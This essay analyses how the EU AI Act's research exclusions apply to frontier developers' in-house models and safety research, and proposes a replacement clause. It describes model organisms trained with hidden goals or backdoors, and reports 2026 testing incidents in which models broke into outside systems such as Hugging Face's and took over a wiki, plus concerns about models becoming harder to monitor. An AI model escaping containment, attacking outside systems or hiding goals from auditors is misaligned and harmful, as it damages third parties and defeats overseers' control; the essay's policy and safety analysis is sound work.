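Unlike outside evaluators, researchers at frontier developers can inspect a model's weights, retrain it and study versions that are never released. They are also the hardest researchers to write an exemption for, because the same team and model can serve safety, capability and product aims at once. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to cause harm, but also more useful to the company's other researchers and easier to sell.

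A company that sells a frontier model in the EU is its provider under the AI Act and usually has the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. The difficult questions concern models that the company uses only in-house, for some months before a launch or indefinitely.

### Does the Act cover a model that stays inside the company?

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model or system within the company without public release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, which tests advanced models, that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Staff use such models to write code, review security and help develop the next generation of models. The AI Act does not mention internal deployment, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 expressly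 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from it.

The main argument that the Act covers internal deployment starts from its definition of putting into service, which includes supply for the provider's "own use" in the Union. A company that gives its engineers in Dublin an in-house coding agent supplies a system for its own use, and in-house coding is that system's intended purpose. The Act's definition of an AI system does not require users to be outside the company. The Act may also apply if the company runs the agent only in California but colleagues in Dublin use its output.

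A general-purpose model cannot be put into service on its own, so Pistillo relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider puts a system containing it into service. A model can do little research without computing power, access to code and tools for running experiments, and developers provide these by building a system around it. On this argument, almost any serious in-house use would bring the model under the Act as well. The opposite result would also be odd, because the Act would cover a company's in-house use of a modest specialised system but not its use of its most capable general model.

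Pistillo also considers the simpler argument that "placing on the market" itself includes making a model available for the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support this reading by listing a model "used for internal processes" among their examples. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, so Pistillo doubts it will prevail.

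The opposing reading begins with Article 2(1)(a), which defines the providers the Act covers. The provision mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Legislators presumably intended this distinction, since they drew it within a single sentence. The result may not be so odd either. As Pistillo acknowledges, other commentators describe the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems, and the legislators may have wanted lighter coverage of in-house use too.

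Recital 97 also provides that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose agents only ran laboratory experiments could try to rely on this. That would be harder if the agents wrote the code for its next product or screened its job applicants.

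The research exclusions narrow the Act's coverage further, but in Pistillo's view neither excludes all internal deployment. Article 2(8) arguably covers research and testing only until the company starts using the system internally. After that, the company can rely only on Article 2(6), which is limited to systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal deployment in general, with narrow exceptions.

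This conclusion is convincing for AI systems, because "own use" is part of the definition. It is weaker for general-purpose models, where it depends on a recital that cannot create duties by itself and contains an exception. The Act's territorial scope may limit it further. Pistillo says it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union", and a company that kept a model and its output among its staff in the United States would have a good argument that the Act did not apply until release.

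### Three projects at one company

A hypothetical developer sells a frontier model and has a more capable one that only its staff can use. Its alignment team, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, works in an EU office and has three projects.

#### A small model with a hidden goal

The team trains a small model to pursue a hidden goal, then asks colleagues who do not know the goal to find it. The small model is a model organism, like the university team's deceptive model. Pistillo cites several such published experiments, including one in which researchers planted a backdoor in a model and tested whether safety training would remove it. The model with the hidden goal should pass the sole-purpose test if the team trained it from scratch for this experiment and uses it for nothing else.

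It would have few duties even without an exclusion. Suppose it has 1 billion parameters and the team trains it on 20 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training takes

6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

That is about one eight-hundredth of the 10<sup>23</sup> operations that the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

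The exclusion matters more if the team plants the hidden goal in a copy of the company's frontier model. The team may well want to do this, because a small model may not behave as a large one would. The project then depends on whether a research system can qualify for the exclusion when it contains a model that was not built for research, and that question is unsettled.

A good model organism may also acquire a second use. If the colleagues develop a tool that finds the hidden goal, the company may want to check that the tool still works by running it on the flawed model before every product launch. On a strict reading, the model would then no longer exist solely for science. A court that looked to the EU's chemicals rules might be more lenient, because the official guidance on those rules counts routine quality control at laboratory scale as scientific research.

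#### A general model that does alignment research

The team also runs 200 copies of the unreleased frontier model as agents that propose alignment experiments, write the code and analyse the results. Companies already work this way to some extent. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop later ones, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026.

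The unreleased model fails the sole-purpose test because the company trained it for general use. The company could still argue that the agent system around the model exists only for alignment research, and that argument might succeed as long as nobody else in the company used the model. Once the product team runs the same model in its own coding agent, the company has put another, plainly non-scientific system into service. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market because of the coding agent. The alignment team cannot prevent this and may not know about it.

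Article 2(8) covers the company's tests of the agents, but probably not the research that the agents then carry out. The recital's exception for purely internal processes does not help much either, because it excludes processes that are essential for providing a product. The company has to assess and reduce systemic risks in the models it sells, so safety research that informs a launch decision is arguably essential. The exception therefore fits speculative research better than research that the company's safety decisions depend on.

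#### A safety method that improves a product

Finally, the team invents a training method that makes models admit uncertainty more often. Eight months later, the product team uses it to make the company's chatbot more reliable. In a well-known precedent from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly because the goals people care about are hard to write down. The technique later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

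The AI Act regulates systems and models, so the method itself needs no exclusion, but the test models on which the team developed it may. If the team trained those models only to study the method, they can meet the sole-purpose test, and later commercial use of the method should not change the status of completed experiments. But if the product team had planned to use the method from the start, the test models served product-oriented research and only Article 2(8) covers them.

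An authority would have to determine the research's purpose from plans, budgets and messages written at the time, which may well mention both scientific and product aims. Pistillo classes fixes for current AI systems as product research. That rule is clear, but it would deny the scientific exclusion to much of the safety research that turns out to be useful.

### How the projects fare under the six factors

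The EDPB wrote its six-factor test for the GDPR, but the same factors could classify research under the AI Act. They would sometimes produce a different result from the sole-purpose test because they apply to an activity instead of a model. The alignment agents' work could count as research even while the product team used the same model for something else.

| Factor | Model with a hidden goal | Alignment agents | Training method |
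|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Clear hypothesis and a blind test | Needs a plan for each study, not a general instruction to find improvements | Comparison with existing methods |
| Ethical standards | Secure storage of the flawed model | Limits on what the agents may access | Fair treatment of people who rate the answers |
| Verifiability | Strong, since the team can share a small model | Weaker, since outsiders cannot run the agents | Strong if the company publishes the method, weak if it keeps it secret |
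| Independence | Depends on the company's publication rules | The same, and qualified people must supervise the agents | Doubtful if the product team sets the goal |
| Aim | Knowledge of how to detect flaws | Knowledge, if the team keeps product work separate | Mixed, but a commercial interest is allowed |
| Contribution | New evidence about auditing | Depends on the study | A new technique |

Independence is the hardest factor for all three projects. As at the company with the sleep-tracking app, managers may choose the general topic and the budget, but a veto over publication would be hard to defend. At a frontier developer, managers could use a veto to hide a finding that the company's product deceives its users, and those deciding whether to publish it would have the most to lose.

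The company has some good reasons for secrecy. A paper on the hidden goal might show how to conceal one from auditors, and details of the unreleased model might help competitors or thieves. As with outside evaluators, the company could delay a paper or withhold dangerous details without changing the conclusions. If the company and the researchers disagreed about what was dangerous, someone outside the company could decide.

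Using agents also makes it harder to meet the EDPB's expectation that qualified researchers do or supervise the work. Three people who read only the summaries produced by 200 agents are barely supervising it. The team would need to review a sample of the experiments in detail and be able to stop the rest.

For the training method, the six factors arguably give a better result than the sole-purpose test. The team's claim would depend largely on whether it published the method for others to test, which an authority can check, and less on whether anyone hoped to profit. A company that kept the method as a trade secret would have a weak claim even if its motives were good. If legislators instead copied the Council's proposed GDPR definition, independence would become a requirement, and many company teams might not meet it.

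### The risk of arbitrage and the cost of early duties

A broad research label could let developers avoid duties under the AI Act, particularly in public-private partnerships, where companies and universities share money, staff and results. Liane Colonna raised this concern in 2023, when the Act was still a draft, in *The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?* Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it.

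A company might lend a university computing power and pay it to train an experimental model. Both partners could sincerely call the project science. Article 2(6) does not require them to disclose who paid or who sees the results first, and it has no equivalent of the copyright rule on companies' preferential access to results. The company would lose the exclusion if it put the university's model into a product. But it could learn from what worked and what failed, train its own version and rely on Article 2(8) until it used that version.

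A company can also do this without a partner. If hundreds of its employees use an unreleased model every day, the company can call their work testing indefinitely, and outsiders will find it hard to tell testing from ordinary use. The company does not have to file anything to rely on the exclusion. Colonna argues from incentives and does not show how many companies act on them, but under the present rules an authority would have little chance of finding out.

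The opposing concern is that duties which apply too early discourage safety work. Bizzaro and Napolitano argue that approvals and documentation can delay urgent projects until the questions are out of date, and that researchers may start to choose topics that carry less regulatory risk. They add that the unclear boundaries of the exclusions may push research beyond the reach of EU regulation. However, they are writing about research in general, and think that small companies and research centres suffer most. The concern applies less to a frontier developer, which can afford a compliance department.

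Developers have a better argument from incentives than from cost. If every flawed model has to be documented and every alarming result leads to an inquiry, managers may prefer that their safety teams not look for problems. A company can't stop looking altogether, because the Act requires adversarial testing of any model with systemic risk that it sells, but it can cut voluntary, exploratory work such as the model with the hidden goal. Imposing duties on small experiments of that kind would therefore be a mistake. There is much less reason to exempt a team that runs 200 agents on an unreleased frontier model, because the possible harm is greater and securing and recording the work costs little compared with running it.

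### The 2026 laboratory incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations, also during testing. On 2 August the Commission gained its powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their availability and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The OpenAI and Anthropic cases became the first test of how far the research exclusions protect a frontier developer.

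#### What the Commission asked

The Commission first used its new powers within weeks of the incidents. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

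Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. In November it asked for further information on the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a Rapporteur report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

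Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. The main duties at issue are those Article 55 places on providers of models with systemic risk. A breach can cost a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### Did the Act apply during the tests?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly invoked the research exclusions or the models' pre-release status, though their replies to the Commission are not public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made that argument to Euronews. He considers it very clear that the Act does not apply to development and testing, and "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as put into service.

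An unnamed Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

Scannell has the better argument on the wording. Article 2(8) stops applying when someone places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and neither happens merely because a test has effects outside the laboratory. A system is put into service only when it is supplied for its intended purpose, and no developer intends its model to escape. Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, but that hardly helps the Commission, because the term means a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to regulate containment, but it doesn't show that the legislators did so.

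One of the Commission's two better arguments depends on internal deployment. If a company's staff were already using the model in an in-house system in the EU before the test, Recital 97 may mean that the model had been placed on the market by then. A court would need to know who was using the model, where and for what.

The other concerns risk assessment. Pistillo distinguishes whether the Act covers a model that stays in-house from what a provider must do before publicly releasing a covered model. Under Article 55 and the Code of Practice, providers should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, also promise to continue developing a model only if they find the risks acceptable. An escape during testing could then be evidence that the provider of a marketed model had assessed its risks badly, even if the test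 itself was exempt.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar theory from Bloomberg's sources, who said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that Article 2(8) excludes "any" testing before release, and that the Commission cannot bring a test back under the Act by calling it evidence. That reply would be strong if the model never reached the market, but much weaker if the company later sold it.

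#### When a laboratory must report an incident

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Two other incidents involving OpenAI show how uncertain the duty to report is. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the takeover met the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about the RubyGems security incident, although the AI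 Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

The Code of Practice reduces the deterrent effect of reporting by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis points out that the Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions, and that these can require a signatory to reassess its safety framework. This is useful for research because a laboratory can learn from an escape that harmed nobody. But the Code is voluntary. In an open letter to EU leaders, a group of civil society organisations also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the capacity to check those declarations, and to follow requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

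A derogation modelled on the GDPR would have simplified the dispute over the tests. If the Act had applied to laboratory work but relaxed some duties for companies that kept their models contained, the Commission could have asked about containment without first showing that the Act applied. A company that had not taken adequate precautions would have had to meet those duties in full. The present exclusions apply until release or first use, regardless of what precautions a laboratory takes.

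Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the investigations go ahead, both companies will have good reason to plead Article 2(8), and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide when a test ends.

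## Drafting an AI Act exemption from the parts of Article 89

The Court of Justice can decide when a test ends, but only legislators can attach conditions to the exclusion that covers it. Legislators could adopt some of the conditions in the GDPR's research rules, which many researchers already know, without adopting the others.

### Which elements would carry over

A definition based on purpose, open to companies as well as universities, would improve on the sole-purpose test. Such a definition classifies an activity, so a team could do research with a model that someone else built for sale, which Article 2(6) may not allow. But the definition would matter less in the AI Act than in the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the people in a data set give up some control over their data for the sake of knowledge that benefits society, so it matters whether the work will produce such knowledge. A model on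 an isolated server is no more dangerous to the public because its owner hopes to sell it, and Article 2(8) already exempts product development until someone uses or releases the result. Whether work is scientific matters mainly when researchers want an exemption that continues after that point, for example to keep using an experimental system or to share it with other laboratories.

The researcher's burden of proof is the easiest part of Article 89 to carry over to the AI Act. Before starting work, the researcher would write a page naming the question, the model and the people with access, which would take a morning. An authority would then not have to reconstruct the project's purpose later, and it would be harder to relabel ordinary use as testing. The penalty for a missing page should be mild, however, because a doctoral student who lost the whole exemption over it could have to meet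 the duties of a manufacturer.

The GDPR's practice of limiting relief to what the research needs is harder to copy in the AI Act. A controller can apply the GDPR's threshold of serious impairment to one right at a time. The AI Act's high-risk chapter contains a long list of product duties, from quality management to registration in an EU database, and most of them have little purpose in a laboratory. A team that had to justify departing from each one might find it quicker to comply. Legislators could instead lift these duties as a group and apply the threshold only to the few rules that protect people in an experiment, such as the duty to tell them they are talking to a machine.

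Article 89's requirement for proportionate safeguards is worth copying in principle, but the EDPB lists seventeen kinds of safeguard without setting a minimum. That would leave AI teams unsure what they must do, as it already leaves others. The exemption should leave out the room Article 89 gives to national law, because this would divide it into 27 versions, one for each member state.

The timing of the AI Act's duties also makes Article 89 hard to copy. The GDPR's duties start when a controller collects personal data, so a researcher who ignores the safeguards loses relief from duties that already apply. Most duties under the AI Act start only at first use or release, so before then a researcher has little to gain from meeting the conditions of an exemption. This is true whether a university is keeping a harmless model on a server or a company is keeping a very dangerous one. The Act would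 therefore have to impose any safeguards for dangerous laboratory work as duties in their own right, rather than as conditions of an exemption.

### Whom the safeguards protect

Article 89 protects the people in a data set, whom the researcher can usually identify or at least count. The researcher can inform them, replace their names with codes and delete their records, and each measure reduces their risk.

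A frontier model can endanger people who have no connection to the research. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, nobody at Hugging Face had joined a study or could have withdrawn from it. Training and testing the models entirely on synthetic data would have satisfied Article 89(1), but the break-in would have been just as possible.

The EDPB asks researchers to consider harm to participants' families and friends, so protection under the GDPR extends slightly beyond the people in the data set. But the harm must still come from the use of personal data. Consent doesn't address other harms either. A patient can weigh the risks of a drug trial and decline, but no researcher can ask everyone who might suffer if someone used a model to attack a power grid.

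### What could replace data minimisation

Article 89's order of preference, from anonymous to coded to identifiable data, would still be useful. An AI team could likewise start with a small or outdated model, move to a capable model without the dangerous skill if the first could not answer the question, and use the full model only in isolation.

Limits on capability are the closest equivalent to data minimisation. A team can pick a weaker model, or leave material such as virology papers out of the training data. This can greatly reduce what the team is able to learn. For example, it cannot study whether models hide abilities from testers if its model lacks those abilities.

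**Access** covers who can reach the model and which other systems it can reach. The GDPR's secure environments deal with the first. An agent that writes and runs code also needs to be kept on a closed network, without passwords it could use elsewhere.

**Scale** means the number of copies, the length of a run and the computation it uses. A laboratory can easily log all three. They are weak measures of danger on their own, but a limit on scale can keep the work small enough for people to supervise.

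**Secure storage** matters because nobody can recall stolen weights. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described five levels of security for model weights, from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop the most capable states. Even the highest level would achieve little for the university team with the deceptive model, because anyone can download the base model and only the team's additions are worth protecting.

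**Staged release** lets researchers look for harm before they release more. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and reported no strong evidence of misuse in that time. Outside researchers had to wait nine months for the full model. The method also stops working at the last stage, because a public upload is permanent.

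An authority can check containment by inspecting access lists, logs and storage, without understanding the science. Capability is much harder to check, because a test that fails to bring out an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. An exemption should therefore rely mainly on containment. Well-documented limits on capability could justify lighter containment, much as good pseudonymisation reduces the need for other GDPR safeguards.

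### Are ethics committees equipped to judge these hazards?

Research ethics committees grew out of medicine, and most of their rules concern the people who take part in a study. The US federal rule on research with human participants explicitly excludes the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from the risks a review board should weigh. European rules vary, but some have a similar effect. Under the Swedish Act, whether a study needs review depends largely on the type of data and what researchers do to participants. A team in Stockholm that trained a model to break into computers, without using volunteers or personal data, would probably never come before a committee.

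Evidence on how committees handle AI is limited. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew partly on workshops with committee members and researchers. It found that many committees lacked the expertise, training and resources to assess AI research, and struggled with harms that emerge after a project has begun. Workshops can show that members feel unprepared, but not how often they approve projects they should have stopped.

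Stanford University tried a different kind of review, in which applicants to a large AI grant programme could not receive their money until they had described their project's risks to society and discussed with a faculty panel how to reduce them. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the first year. All the researchers who responded were willing to repeat the process, and 58 per cent felt it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, with a margin of error from 37 to 77 per cent, and the researchers were judging their own work. Still, the result suggests that academics will accept questions about people outside the study if the answers come quickly and from colleagues. The issues the panel raised most often included harm to minority groups, the representativeness of data, and dual use (the risk that others turn useful research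 to harmful ends). Dual use is the closest of these to the hazards of frontier models, but few universities employ the specialists needed to judge it well.

Biosafety is a better model for those hazards, because its rules protect people outside the laboratory. A 2009 EU directive governs work with genetically modified micro-organisms in closed facilities. The user first assesses the risk to human health and the environment and assigns the work to one of four classes, each with its own containment measures. The user must notify the authority before using the premises for the first time. After that, the user can start work in the lowest class without further notification if it keeps a record of the assessment. Work in the two highest classes needs the authority's written consent. The authority must decide within 45 days if it has already approved the premises for such work, and within 90 days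 otherwise. American institutions have biosafety committees of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution.

Under the directive, a small laboratory can look up its class and know what to do, whereas Article 89 leaves that question open. But AI models would be harder to classify. Biologists can classify a microbe largely by what it is known to do to people, while AI researchers have much less experience to draw on, and a model's abilities can change when someone gives it a new tool. Biosafety rules also do not prevent every mistake. In 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out anthrax bacteria that it wrongly believed were dead, potentially exposing dozens of staff.

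It would be sensible for existing ethics committees to review the treatment of participants and for a small group of specialists to review hazards. This group could be attached to the AI Act's scientific panel, which already brings together independent experts, and serve the whole EU. Twenty-seven national committees would compete for the same few specialists. A review board inside a frontier AI company would have the necessary knowledge but also a stake in the outcome.

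### An illustrative clause

The following text would replace Article 2(6) and leave Article 2(8) in place for ordinary product development.

> 1. Scientific research is systematic work that aims to add to or test general knowledge, follows the methods and ethical standards of its field, and opens its methods and findings to expert scrutiny. Companies may carry it out and profit from it. Researchers may delay or restrict the release of details to protect safety, personal data or trade secrets, but nobody may suppress their conclusions.
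> 2. The duties in Chapters III and V do not apply to scientific research if the researcher records in advance the question, the model, the people with access and the foreseeable risks, including risks to people who take no part. The researcher shall use the least capable model, the narrowest access and the smallest scale that can answer the question. If people take part, an ethics committee must approve the research. Approval in one member state is valid in all.
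> 3. With the committee's approval, the researcher may postpone giving the information that Article 50 requires if giving it on time would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The researcher may also study a practice that Article 5 prohibits, in order to measure or prevent harm, if the study itself is not likely to cause significant harm. This does not extend to child sexual abuse material.
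> 4. Hazardous research is work, scientific or not, on a model that could cause serious harm outside the laboratory beyond what publicly available models already make possible. The AI Office shall publish criteria. Despite Articles 2(8) and 3(63), whoever carries out such work shall obtain an independent review before starting, contain the model as the review requires, and report any escape or theft to the AI Office. The review may take no longer than 45 days.
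> 5. All other duties remain. The relief does not cover use for another purpose, or supply to anyone except named researchers who accept these conditions. Publishing a paper does not end the relief, and later commercial use does not affect completed research.

Chapters III and V set the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Researchers without these duties do not need the relief, so the three students who studied true and false statements in an open model would not have to write anything or ask anyone for permission. The third paragraph lets a university test an emotion-recognition product that it did not build, which the current exclusions do not allow.

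The fourth paragraph differs most from Article 89. It creates duties where the AI Act may have none today, and it applies to companies whether or not they call their work science. The comparison with public models is meant to protect universities. Without it, the criteria would eventually apply to every laboratory that had downloaded a good open model, even though securing one copy of a model that is already public protects nobody. However, the comparison also means that each powerful open release would lower the standard for everyone else.

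#### The deceptive model

Under Article 2(6), the university team's position depends on whether a research system can qualify when it contains someone else's general-purpose model. The team would not need to settle that question under the draft clause, because its work is plainly scientific and the clause sets no condition on why the base model was developed.

If its system would be subject to high-risk or general-purpose duties, the team writes its page and tries the smaller of two suitable models first. It needs ethics approval only if it recruits volunteers. The fourth paragraph probably does not apply, because a model that lies in a few narrow settings adds little to what anyone can already download. The team can publish its paper, send the weights to three named laboratories and keep its relief. If it releases the weights publicly, the Act's ordinary rules decide whether the release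 creates duties, which it usually would not for a fine-tune that uses a tiny share of the original model's training computation.

#### The alignment agents

The company with 200 copies of an unreleased frontier model is a harder case. Its alignment team's research can count as scientific, and so qualify for research relief, if the team writes a plan for each study and lets outsiders examine the findings. What the product team does with the same model does not affect that relief. The product team's coding agent gets no research relief, and the Act's ordinary rules apply to it from its first use.

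The model almost certainly meets the criteria for hazardous research, so the company needs a review before it starts. The reviewers would look at the closed network, who can stop the agents, and how many agents there are. Suppose each agent finishes five experiments a day, the reviewers want people to check one in twenty, and each check takes twenty minutes. Two hundred agents would produce 1,000 experiments a day, and the 50 checks would take nearly 17 hours. Three researchers working eight-hour days have 24 hours in total, so they could manage, but with little time for anything else. With 400 agents, the checks would take more than 33 hours, and the company would have to hire more people or run fewer agents. These figures are invented, but reviewers could use the same calculation to limit scale without an AI equivalent of the tonne.

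Even with the clause, the EU would have little power over the work if the company kept the model, its staff and its output in California. Legislators could require a company to hand over the laboratory's safety records when it later brought the model to the European market. That requirement would cover most frontier developers, but not a company that never sold the model in the EU.

#### How the clause could go wrong

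A company could abuse the rule on named researchers. It could offer an unreleased chatbot to 300 corporate customers as a "research preview", have an employee of each customer sign the conditions, and charge for access. It would then be selling a product without meeting the duties that apply to products. An authority could answer that a customer who tests the chatbot on its own accounts and shows nobody the results is not doing scientific research, but it would have to show this for each customer separately. A ban on charging more than the cost of supply would remove most of the incentive.

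A company could abuse the exemption less visibly by never testing a model for dangerous abilities and then saying it had no reason to seek a review. The AI Office's criteria would therefore have to include facts that any developer would know, such as the amount of computation used in training.

A small team could manage the page of records but may struggle with the wait for ethics approval. Suppose five people at a university want 30 volunteers to try an experimental tutoring system, and their ethics committee meets every two months. They could miss a conference deadline over a study with hardly any risk. A fast track for such studies would help, and many universities already have one. The team also might not know about the rule. Wernick and Meding cite research in which only about a sixth of doctors said they were "very familiar" with the GDPR, well after its adoption. People who have never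 heard of an exemption's conditions can break them and lose its protection, whereas the present exclusions protect them anyway. A team that breaks the second paragraph should therefore get time to fix the problem before it loses any relief.

### Four routes to reform

A clause like this one would require amending the AI Act, and reformers have less drastic options. The newest is the European Research Area Act (ERA Act), which the Commission proposed on 2 December 2026, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica* (2026). EU-LIFE, an alliance of life-science institutes, calls it the first regulation the EU has proposed specifically to create a better single market for research (*ERA Act proposal*). A definition of scientific research in that law could in principle also serve the AI Act.

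| Route | Legal step | Support | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the exclusions and explain them | Commission guidelines | Finck; Bizzaro and Napolitano; Wernick and Meding, who would also accept a revision | Promised, with no date |
| Amend Article 2 | A Commission proposal, then agreement between the Parliament and the Council | Wernick and Meding, if guidance does not settle the matter | No proposal known; the AI Omnibus left the exclusions as they were |
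| Create a separate safe harbour | Company promises, a revised Code of Practice, or legislation | Longpre and colleagues, and the researchers who signed their open letter | The Code protects evaluators whom signatories select |
| Share a definition through the ERA Act | Adoption by the Parliament and the Council, and a reference to it in the AI Act | EU-LIFE welcomes the act, though not for this purpose | Proposed; the Parliament and the Council can now begin work |

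Guidance is the quickest route and costs small teams nothing. The Commission could confirm that a research system may include a general-purpose model, and that an occasional free release by a university is not a commercial activity. Those two clarifications would solve more everyday problems than anything in the illustrative clause. But guidelines can only interpret the law, so they cannot require a company to keep a model contained or protect a release that Article 2 does not cover. Wernick and Meding think the difficulty arose in the drafting, because legislators were used to writing research exceptions for other technologies and did not sufficiently recognise that the scientific output of AI research may itself be what the law regulates.

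An amendment could deal with that, and the institutions can move fast. The AI Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, but they had a deadline because the high-risk rules were about to apply. They also wanted to reduce burdens, and critics such as Raposo still think they did too little. New conditions on research would go against that aim unless they came with something researchers want, such as protection for sharing models. Reopening Article 2 is also risky for supporters of safeguards, because a majority might widen the exclusion instead. The laboratory incidents of 2026 are the best argument for trying, although so far the Commission has responded by using its existing powers to question the companies.

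Under a safe harbour of the kind Longpre and colleagues proposed, AI companies would promise not to sue evaluators or ban their accounts. It could work alongside any of the other routes, and adding it to a revised Code of Practice would not need a vote in the Parliament. It does little about dangerous research inside the companies, since they are the ones making the promise.

### What the ERA Act could and could not do

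The proposed ERA Act would mainly let researchers and knowledge move freely around Europe, but it would also protect the freedom of research. *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom* (Maassen and Palmowski, 2026) describes how researchers could choose their own questions and methods and draw conclusions that public authorities dislike. Authorities could not require political or ideological approval for research questions. A review of hazardous AI research would have to respect this rule. Reviewers could insist on a better-protected server, but they could not reject a project because its findings might embarrass a government.

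Researchers could also choose how and when to publish, subject to "lawfully agreed" arrangements with funders. Depending on how courts read that phrase, a contract that lets a sponsor block a paper might be acceptable under the ERA Act but still count against the project under the EDPB's six factors. So even with a common definition, legislators would have to agree on how much independence it requires.

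The European Parliament had wanted more on standards of conduct, and its *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* of March 2026 asked for a separate law on the freedom of scientific research, with minimum standards for ethical conduct, integrity and institutional independence. Such standards would be useful for an AI exemption, because a phrase such as "the ethical standards of its field" means little in a field as young as AI safety.

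A shared definition would prevent the same work from counting as science under one law but not the other. Wyber notes a related inconsistency between the Commission, which is spending heavily to attract AI researchers to Europe, and some members of the Parliament, who would exclude AI development from the GDPR's definition of research. But Article 2(6) currently lifts every duty in the Act, so a definition broad enough for the GDPR would be safe there only with conditions attached.

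The ERA Act also would not change the AI Act automatically. In June, the Parliament's research service expected the proposal to rest on Articles 179 and 182 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concern research policy (EPRS, 2026). The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the single market. A court might look to one law when it interprets the other, but it would not have to. An express reference in the AI Act would be safer, though that would require an amendment too.

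The Digital Omnibus may produce a definition sooner, because the Council of the EU has had a position on it since October. Science Europe prefers a definition based on methods, which would suit safety research, since such research often starts with a flaw in a product already on sale.
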